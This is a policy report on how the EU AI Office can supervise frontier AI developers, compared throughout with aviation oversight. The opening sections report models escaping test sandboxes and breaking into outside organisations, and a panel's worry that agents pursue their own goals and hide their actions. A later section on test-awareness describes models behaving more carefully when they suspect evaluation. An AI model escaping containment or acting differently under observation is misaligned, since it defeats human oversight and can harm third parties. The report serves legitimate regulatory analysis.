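In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations.

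By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

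The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the EU's expert panel, studied the OpenAI incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

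The AI Office would need different information depending on which explanation is correct. If the cause was poor security, it should ask how the company isolates its test environments. If the cause was how the models were trained, better isolation would contain the next incident without making it less likely, so the AI Office would also need to know what the company had changed in training.

### The first requests for information

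The incidents came to light just before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. On 31 July senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 2 August developers became legally required to answer the Commission's formal questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

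The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to the news site Euractiv, which reported them on 26 August.

The safety questions were about everyday practice, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported:

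- how the company protects its models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Those questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

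Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. She said they included developers of the most advanced models, but that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

The Commission's tone became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about the incidents, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it was unusual for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

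On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the EU's scientific panel to discuss loss of control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

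The Commission described the new requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They required the two companies to list all instances in which their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The scientific panel had contributed questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, the requests also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

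Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could begin that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The companies might dispute its authority over the incidents, since the Act exempts research and testing before release and both incidents happened during tests.

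### Fixed schedules and reactions to events

Supervision after an event has the advantage that it can focus on known problems. In its October requests, the AI Office asked two companies about specific failures, including any they had not yet made public. A routine audit planned a year earlier might have concentrated on something else. Aviation authorities also react to events. They collect safety information between audits and can shorten the audit cycle for an airline whose performance has declined.

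The drawback of waiting for incidents is that the authority learns only of those that come to light. OpenAI and Anthropic noticed their incidents and disclosed them. A provider with weaker monitoring might not notice that its model had left a test environment, and a less candid one might not disclose it. Neither would have received the October questions. Over time, this could discourage disclosure if companies learn that they can avoid an investigation by keeping quiet. Aviation authorities still audit an airline that has reported no problems for two years, and an experienced inspector may find the lack of reports suspicious.

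Regular visits also give inspectors a baseline. If they know how an airline handled reports in 2025, they can tell in 2027 whether it has improved. When the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed since the incidents, it could start from the companies' Frameworks and Model Reports, but it had no earlier audits of its own.

The August requests came closer to routine supervision because they covered ordinary practices and did not depend on an accident at a particular company. If the AI Office put the same questions to every provider each year, it could compare the answers across companies and over time. But it left out the providers it already knew well, so it lost part of that comparison. Close dialogue is also a poor reason to skip formal questions, as the FAA's extensive contact with Southwest shows.

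Aviation's 24-month cycle would make little sense for AI, since a leading developer can release several generations of models in that time. A shorter cycle would cost more and might force the AI Office to postpone urgent work on a dangerous model to complete a routine review of a harmless one. Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering expert on the UN panel, named aviation among the fields where people have learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that such practices may not be enough once AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

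A schedule also lets an outside auditor measure how much supervision a regulator has failed to carry out. Transport Canada had a plan that listed its inspections, so the Auditor General could show that the department had missed a third of them. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to have such a plan, so an auditor would have no comparable way to measure what the Office had missed.

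## What inspectors and the AI Office may see and test

An aviation inspector may enter an airline's hangar at any hour, read the maintenance records and travel on the next flight. The AI Office has no right to enter an AI company's offices, but it can demand access to a model's code and internal workings, which is deeper access than an aviation inspector normally has to an aircraft.

### What an airline has to open

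ORO.GEN.140 requires an operator to give inspectors access "at any time" to any facility, aircraft, document, record or procedure relevant to its activity. That wording is from *ORO.GEN.140 Access*, the version applied by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The EU version, a European Commission regulation, also requires the airline to give access to ramp inspectors and to the authorities of other member states where it operates.

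If an airline contracts part of its activity to a company without a certificate for that work, it must make sure the authority can inspect the contractor too. This rule appears in EASA's *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system*.

Inspectors may board commercial flights and stay on the aircraft. The captain may bar them from the cockpit for safety reasons, but not from the cabin. From a seat behind the pilots, an inspector can see whether a crew approaching the mountain airport checks the tailwind limit or assumes the wind is within it.

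ORO.GEN.140 lists places, objects and records, but not people. Inspectors talk to staff during audits anyway, and an airline that told its mechanics to keep quiet would have trouble showing that its reporting system works. For organisations that EASA supervises directly, Article 83 of the EU's basic aviation law, reproduced in EASA's *SECTION I* (2018), explicitly lets the agency require oral explanations of any relevant fact, document or procedure, enter premises and copy records. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter, EASA must get it first.

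An airline that refuses the authority access puts its certificate at risk, because the certificate is valid only while the authority has access. The CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* lists keeping inspectors out of the facilities as a level 1 finding, the most serious grade, alongside fraud and falsified documents. The authority doesn't have to prove that anything unsafe was happening inside.

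Refusing access leads to an automatic level 1 finding only if the refusal takes place during normal operating hours and the authority has asked twice in writing. EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* keeps both conditions for the EU. An airline that turns an inspector away outside those hours still breaches ORO.GEN.140, but does not automatically receive a level 1 finding.

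### Asking for documents

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers over models as three escalating steps. The office can request information, then evaluate the model, and finally demand corrective measures.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act already obliges providers to keep, such as the description of how they trained and tested a model. It can also request "any additional information" that the AI Office needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

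The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a formal request, but it is not required to.

If a company's Model Report concludes that its new model gives hackers little help, the AI Office could ask for the complete test records, the results of any tests left out of the report, and the internal memo that recommended release. The phrase "any additional information" is broad enough to cover all of these if they are relevant to compliance. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the company searches its own files, whereas an aviation inspector who asks for one maintenance record can also look at the records next to it.

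### When the AI Office may run its own tests

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, but the Board has no veto. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may then evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
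- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel

Aviation inspectors don't have to find an operator's documents insufficient before they inspect. They can board an aircraft whose paperwork is flawless, partly to check whether the paperwork is true. If the AI Office had to wait for a gap in the documents, a provider with complete but misleading documents would be less likely to be evaluated than an honest provider with incomplete ones.

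The condition matters less for the most capable models because it does not apply to investigations of systemic risk. If the AI Office suspects that a model could help people attack power grids, it can evaluate the model without first requesting information and finding the answer inadequate. It doesn't need an alert from the scientific panel either, because the words "in particular" allow other grounds. The three powers increase in severity, but the AI Office does not have to use them in order in these cases.

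Before it requests access to a model, the AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. It can evaluate a model before the Commission opens formal proceedings that could end in a fine.

Nothing obliges the AI Office to evaluate any model, however, whereas EASA's *Article 62* (2018) requires aviation authorities to carry out inspections and audits.

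### How far into the model

The Act mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, adds detail by listing kinds of access that the European Commission may request. The uses in the table are illustrations.

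| Access to | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| The API | Send the model thousands of prompts, as a customer could, and study the answers |
| Internal versions or tools | Test the model without the filters that block dangerous answers for the public |
| Source code | Check whether a safeguard in the Model Report exists and works as described |
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Retrain a copy to stop refusing requests, and see what it can then do |
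| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the provider protects the model against theft |
| The system's state during a conversation | Change what the model has in memory and see whether its behaviour changes |

The AI Office's access to a model must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so it can't demand the model's weights to check copyright paperwork. Within that limit, it may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for other kinds of access too.

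The Commission's decision may set minimum standards for speed and capacity as well as a deadline. Otherwise, a provider could formally comply but still make an evaluation useless, for example by supplying a connection so slow that a week's tests take six months. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

The regulation mentions access to weights but does not specify whether evaluators may take a copy away or must work on the provider's machines. Taking a copy would give them more freedom, but it would also create a second place from which the weights could be stolen. Article 92 requires only the provider to give access, although a cloud company may own the hosting infrastructure. The aviation rule on contractors covers the same situation more clearly.

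### Turning off the provider's logs

Article 2 lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. AI companies normally record what people ask their models, so without this power a provider could read the AI Office's prompts and learn which dangers worried the evaluators. It might then train the model to answer those prompts safely, or block them, without fixing the underlying problem.

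An unannounced inspection of an airline serves a similar purpose to turning off the logs during a model evaluation. The airline has no time to prepare, because it knows neither the date nor what the inspector will look at. Turning off the logs hides only the evaluation questions. The provider still receives a formal decision with a deadline, so it knows that an evaluation is coming and has time to prepare.

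Even with better secrecy about prompts, a provider could give the evaluators a more careful version of its model than the one it sells. The AI Office could guard against that by also testing a released model through an ordinary customer account, comparing the answers, and investigating any differences.

Disabling logs also makes it harder for providers to detect intruders and misuse during an evaluation, when outsiders may be working with some of the company's most valuable secrets. That is a good reason to disable only the logs that would reveal the tests, and for the AI Office to keep its own logs of the evaluation.

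### Offices and employees

Articles 88 to 94 set out the AI Office's supervisory powers over general-purpose models. They cover the Commission's exclusive competence, monitoring, the scientific panel's alerts, requests for information, evaluations, corrective measures and providers' procedural rights. None gives officials a right to enter premises or interview employees.

The implementing regulation doesn't fill the gap. Employee-level access covers the model, not the employee's messages or meetings. EU courts require a clear legal basis before officials enter a company's premises, and a technical regulation under Article 92 would be a weak basis for arguing that access to hosting infrastructure includes visiting a data centre.

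The EU had already given the Commission stronger powers in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which applies special rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. Article 68 lets them interview anyone who consents, and Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms.

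| | Authority supervising an airline | AI Office supervising a model provider | Commission supervising a very large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | On the spot, at any time | On request, sent by the provider | On request, or on the spot during an inspection |
| Premises | Any relevant facility | No right of entry | Entry, with power to seal rooms |
| Staff | Questions during audits, though ORO.GEN.140 does not mention them | No power to interview | Questions during inspections, and interviews by consent |
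| Product | Aircraft on the ground and in flight | Code, weights and internal state of the model | Databases and algorithms |

The AI Office can examine the product more closely than an inspector supervising an airline can, but it can examine the organisation less closely. This is partly because aviation divides the work. The airline's inspector has little need for the source code of an aircraft's flight computers, because EASA has already certified the design. Nobody certifies AI models in this way, so the AI Office has to look at both the model and the company that runs it.

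The weaker access to the organisation matters because a safety framework depends on what people do with it. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary on unreleased models, Zhang Ying cites outside security experts who looked at the background to OpenAI's summer incident. They found that OpenAI staff had seen models communicating in unexpected ways during tests in May and June but had let the training continue. Zhang notes that OpenAI's August report on the incident left this out. A test of the finished model might reveal the behaviour, but the AI Office would want to interview the staff involved separately to learn who noticed it, whom they told and why nobody stopped the training. With its present powers, it can put these questions to the company in writing and compare the reply with any whistleblower reports.

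Readers can miss a decision even when a developer discloses it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that when OpenAI tested the abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declined a dangerous task could have done it. The choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but a reader could easily take it for a technical detail. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that the AI Office can ask every provider about the same ones. The list would make written requests more useful, but it would not show whether the reason a company gives is the one that persuaded its managers.

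The AI Office may have another legal basis for entering a provider's premises. Before the Digital Omnibus revised it, Article 75 of the AI Act gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over products that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Under the EU's general rules on product safety checks, those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. But they are meant for checking the product, so a provider would have good grounds to object if officials inspecting a chatbot started auditing its Framework.

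### Models that the company has not released

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, which raised the question of whether the AI Office can examine a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act gives no clear answer.

Zhang sets out the narrower reading, which rests on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that a research model the company never meant to release falls outside the rules, however dangerous it is. Zhang accepts that other interpretations are possible.

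The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run in which the model acquires most of its knowledge. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on a May incident in which models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. That acknowledgement makes sense only if the duty to report can cover models under test.

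Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The Act's recitals offer some support. They exempt models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but a model that reaches the internet by mistake doesn't fit that description well.

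The dispute matters more for some models than for others. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat later versions that a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. A test version of a model already on sale in the EU would therefore be covered, even if customers never get that version. If the company plans to release a model from that run but hasn't released any yet, the model is covered from the start under the Commission's reading, but only from release under the narrower one.

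The hardest case is a model that the company intends to keep for itself. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, quoted by Andrš, OpenAI wrote that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Companies may also use such models to develop the next generation of AI, so leaving them out would exclude some of the work that most needs watching.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He attributes this to the Act's origin as product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

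The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but the narrower reading is closer to the definitions. Until a court decides, the AI Office has a stronger legal case when it asks a provider of released models how it manages risks during development, as it did in its autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. That is information about a company the Act plainly covers. A demand for the weights of a model that has never been released would be much easier to contest.

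Aviation avoids this problem because its rules apply to flying, whether or not anyone has sold the aircraft. A manufacturer needs a permit to fly to test an uncertified prototype, with approved conditions on where and how the aircraft may fly. Two American states have moved a little in the same direction for AI. According to Huxiu, California requires large developers to report quarterly on the risks of using their models internally, and Illinois requires annual external audits.

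### Companies outside the EU

Most leading developers have their headquarters and much of their research staff in the United States. The AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's requests and can receive its letters. Having a representative in the EU does not by itself give the AI Office access to the developer's engineers, servers or model weights.

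Remote access makes distance less important, because a company in San Francisco can give evaluators in Brussels access through an API or a secure connection. This is harder to arrange with an aircraft. If the company refuses, the EU can fine it or restrict its model in the European market, but EU officials can't seize the model's weights in California. The AI Office's power over the company therefore depends on how much the company wants to do business in Europe.

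Powers like those in the Digital Services Act would only partly help. Officials could inspect a company's Dublin office, but the staff they find there might be lawyers and salespeople who have never seen the model misbehave in a test.

Aviation relies on cooperation between states. A foreign airline's home authority supervises it, EASA decides whether it may fly commercially to the EU, and European inspectors can board its aircraft when they land. When EASA itself investigates abroad, it must follow the other country's law and get any permission needed to enter premises. The United States has no agency that certifies AI developers and whose inspections the AI Office could rely on. An agreement with the US government could allow joint visits, but that government would have to accept European officials in the offices of some of the country's most valuable companies.

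The UK relies on companies to give access voluntarily. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Martino Lena. Unlike the institute, the AI Office has a legal right of access, at least for models that the Act covers.

### When the model suspects a test

Even with full access, an evaluation may not show how a model behaves elsewhere. The model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario, and act more carefully than it would with a customer.

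A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may still behave as it would have otherwise. But an evaluator who sees good behaviour can no longer be sure of the reason. In a similar case, regulators measured clean exhaust from Volkswagen diesels because the cars' software recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it.

Because of this problem, evaluations can show that a model is dangerous with more confidence than they can show that it is safe. If a model writes a working attack on a power station's control system during an evaluation, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have held back. If it refuses, the evaluator learns little about what it can do, so OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes makes sense.

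Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help, because a model may recognize a likely test without mentioning it. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but still released the model.

The deeper access in Article 2 could be most valuable here. With access to a model's weights and internal state, evaluators can look for the patterns of activity that go with suspecting a test, suppress them and run the test again. They can't do this through an ordinary API. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. The method is imperfect because suppressing one pattern can disturb others.

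Cockpit inspectors face a similar difficulty, because pilots follow procedures more carefully when an inspector is watching. One remedy is to record flights that no inspector observes. The European Commission's air operations rules require airlines to run a flight data monitoring programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, and forbid them to use it to punish crews. The closest equivalent for AI would be records of how a model behaves in everyday use. The AI Office could request a sample under Article 91, with users' personal details removed, and compare it with what its own evaluators saw.

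## Staff, technical skill and delegated work

An authority can make little use of a right to inspect a model's weights unless it has staff who know how to work with them. In July 2026 the AI Office's safety unit, which covers every provider's most capable models, had 38 staff. In 2022 the FAA had 107 people overseeing Boeing alone, and it still delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

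### Working out how many inspectors to hire

An aviation authority in the EU must have enough qualified staff for its tasks. *Annex to ED Decision 2012/016/R* (2012), EASA's guidance for authorities, gives a method for calculating how many staff are enough, simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The authority counts the organisations it certifies. For each type, it sets a standard number of audits and inspections per cycle and estimates how many working days each one takes, including preparation, the report and follow-up. It then works out how many days an inspector has left for this work after training, paperwork, other projects, leave and a reserve for emergencies.

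Suppose an authority supervises 20 airlines on a two-year cycle. Each airline needs ten audits of 15 working days and 30 inspections of two days, which comes to 210 days, or 4,200 for the 20 airlines. New applications and changes to existing certificates add another 300 days. If each inspector has 250 days available per cycle, the authority needs 18 inspectors.

The authority then adjusts the total for risk, as it does when it plans its audits. If it has only 14 inspectors, it knows how much work it will have to drop. The calculation is reliable only if the data is. In 2013 the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA, which then had about 4,000 inspectors, could not rely on its staffing model because much of the model's data was incomplete or outdated.

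The AI Act does not require the AI Office to make such a calculation, but the Office could use the same method. Suppose it supervises ten providers that each release three models a year. Reviewing a provider's Framework and its answers to information requests takes 90 working days a year, reading a Model Report takes 60, and evaluating a model takes 150. If each employee has 125 days a year for this work, the Office needs 34 people to evaluate one model per provider and 58 to evaluate all three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the Office's staffing needs depend on whether it tests models itself or mostly reads the companies' results.

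### What inspectors have to know

Under EASA's guidance, a new inspector's training should cover aviation law, auditing, risk assessment, technical subjects, human factors (how people make mistakes and how equipment and procedures encourage them), and an inspector's rights and duties. It also includes a period of learning on the job, and refresher courses follow as the rules and the industry change. Many inspectors have already had a career in aviation. Those who watch airline crews at work are usually experienced pilots, and those who inspect hangars are often licensed mechanics.

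No comparable profession exists for frontier AI. The AI Act requires national authorities to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but for the AI Office it says only that the Commission shall develop the EU's expertise through it. Most of the safety unit's staff nevertheless have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, before the enforcement powers began.

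Cybersecurity experts are well placed to examine how a model escaped from a test environment. But it takes a biologist to judge whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, and someone who has trained large models to judge whether one hides its intentions. A unit of 38 people may have only one or two specialists in each field. EASA warns authorities in its guidance against relying on individuals, because the work has to continue when someone falls ill or leaves.

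### Who pays for supervision

In Europe, aviation companies pay for part of their own supervision. EASA has a budget of more than €200 million a year, most of it from fees and charges for work such as certifying new aircraft designs. The EU budget covers other tasks, such as preparing rules. National authorities also charge for certificates and oversight, though the share of costs these charges cover varies by country. In the United States, taxes on air tickets and fuel pay for much of the FAA's work, and the agency does not bill airlines for inspections. Its aviation safety division had about $1.7 billion in 2024.

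AI providers pay no supervisory fee under the AI Act, so the AI Office depends on the EU budget. The largest online platforms, by contrast, pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income under the Digital Services Act.

A fee would let the AI Office grow with the number of companies it supervises. A regulator can start to treat companies as customers even when they don't pay it, although this is the usual worry about fees. In the 2000s the FAA ran a "customer service initiative" for the airlines it inspected, which Congress criticised after the Southwest scandal of 2008.

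### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in six units, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). About half work on enforcing the Act, with 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI Safety unit. The other four units deal with robotics, AI for societal good, innovation and policy coordination, and health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Most of their work is to promote and fund AI, though their staff may well know a lot about it.

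Other counts of the safety unit range from 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to "over 40" (Virkkunen's reply). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times put it at about 40 in late September. These differences are small enough that they could come from different dates or ways of counting.

More staff should arrive in 2027. The Commission proposed 38 additional employees for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU budget. The European Parliament approved that budget on 25 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), but the headline totals do not show whether it includes funding for all 38 posts.

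In a call for applicants, the European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract agents over 2027. It is looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, mainly for the two enforcement units. These may be largely the same posts as the 38, so adding the figures together could count posts twice. Contract agents can normally stay at the Commission for only six years, so some will leave just as they have become experienced supervisors.

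The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whose fields include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises national authorities too, and most members have other jobs, so it adds less capacity than 60 extra employees would.

The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who supports its work on testing and evaluating models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports his appointment. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in the autumn of 2025.

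### How many people the drafters wanted

In their July 2025 statement, the chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter also called for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. The text from the Future of Life Institute shows that they were endorsing numbers another group of AI experts had proposed. They did not include a calculation like EASA's.

The AI Office is far from either target. If all 40 contract agents joined the safety unit and nobody left, that unit would have 78 people and the two enforcement units together would have 112. According to Lawfare, a later report by Pour Demain, one of the groups that wrote to EU leaders about verification, set a lower target of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models, with a later deadline of 2030.

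The chairs also worried about how existing staff spent their time. During the drafting, they had seen capable people move from one urgent deadline to the next, while nobody was responsible for following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office. They proposed a separate foresight unit to do this. Without one, the AI Office's tests might be out of date by the time it has hired people to run them.

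### Why London hires faster

The UK AI Security Institute had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The AI Office had also hired good people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, but at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

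Pay is one reason. The AI Office was advertising salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. The UK institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay. Neither can match the leading AI companies, where a sought-after researcher can earn millions. A public body therefore has to attract people who care about the work, and the difference between a decent public salary and a good one may matter more to them than how much a company offered.

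The recruitment process may be easier to fix than the pay. The UK institute has its own head-hunters, who have travelled to California to meet candidates. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The AI Office requires EU citizenship and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Its hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

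### Comparing the headcounts

| Body | Staff | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all six units | 145 in July 2026 | Enforcement, but also research policy, innovation, robotics and health |
| AI Safety unit | 38 in July 2026 | Work on the risks of the most capable models, for all providers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025 | Research and testing, with no law to enforce |
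| EASA | Roughly 800 | Rules, design certification, checks on national authorities and direct supervision of some companies |
| FAA safety inspectors | Roughly 4,000 | Supervision of airlines, workshops, flight schools and pilots, among others |

Most of these figures cannot be used to compare staff per company. The FAA's inspectors supervise several thousand repair stations as well as the airlines, and many of EASA's staff never supervise an airline. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk models, as the Code's drafters assumed, the AI Office's safety unit has roughly 2.5 to 7.6 people per provider.

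The FAA's 107 people for Boeing are a better comparison, because they too dealt with one very large developer of complicated technology. Boeing builds several types of aircraft in large factories, so the FAA needs inspectors for work that has no equivalent at OpenAI. But the FAA could rely on decades of agreed test methods, which the AI Office still has to help develop. A unit with fewer than eight people per provider will have to choose carefully which models to examine, and it will need outside help.

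### What aviation authorities delegate

Aviation authorities have always relied on others for some of their checking. In the EU, an authority can delegate tasks to a "qualified entity", an outside body that meets set conditions. Under EASA's guidance, the entity may do the work for both initial certification and continuing oversight, but the authority must read the results, make the decisions and issue any certificate itself.

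The FAA delegates more. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees who check designs and aircraft on the agency's behalf. An engineer in the unit, still paid by the manufacturer, might review a colleague's calculations for a wing component and confirm that they meet the FAA's standards. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 employees in its unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

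Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA would need an enormous staff to repeat all their work. The arrangement fails if the engineers come under pressure from their employer or if the agency no longer understands what it has delegated, both of which happened with the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

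A team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2019, the team concluded that an authority can delegate extensively without compromising safety if it stays sufficiently involved. The FAA, however, had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

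The transport committee of the US House of Representatives obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the authorised Boeing employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found cases in which authorised employees knew of a problem but did not tell the FAA.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person whom a manufacturer chooses for its delegated unit, and introduced penalties for manufacturers that interfere with that person's work. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of a safety-critical design feature. This requirement addressed a central mistake in the MCAS case, where Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the fault and respond within seconds.

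The FAA had already taken back one delegated task from Boeing. From November 2019, the agency's own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX. In September 2025, the FAA returned part of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

The reforms did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through pay decisions or layoff rankings.

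### The audit after the door plug

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed four bolts that held it in place and had not put them back. The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and found that both had broken rules on controlling manufacturing and handling parts. According to the New York Times, Boeing failed 33 of the 89 product audits.

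This audit covered the factory floor and did not assess the engineers who approve designs for the FAA. It is still relevant to delegation because the FAA had also been relying on Boeing's internal quality checks. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency's approach had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories.

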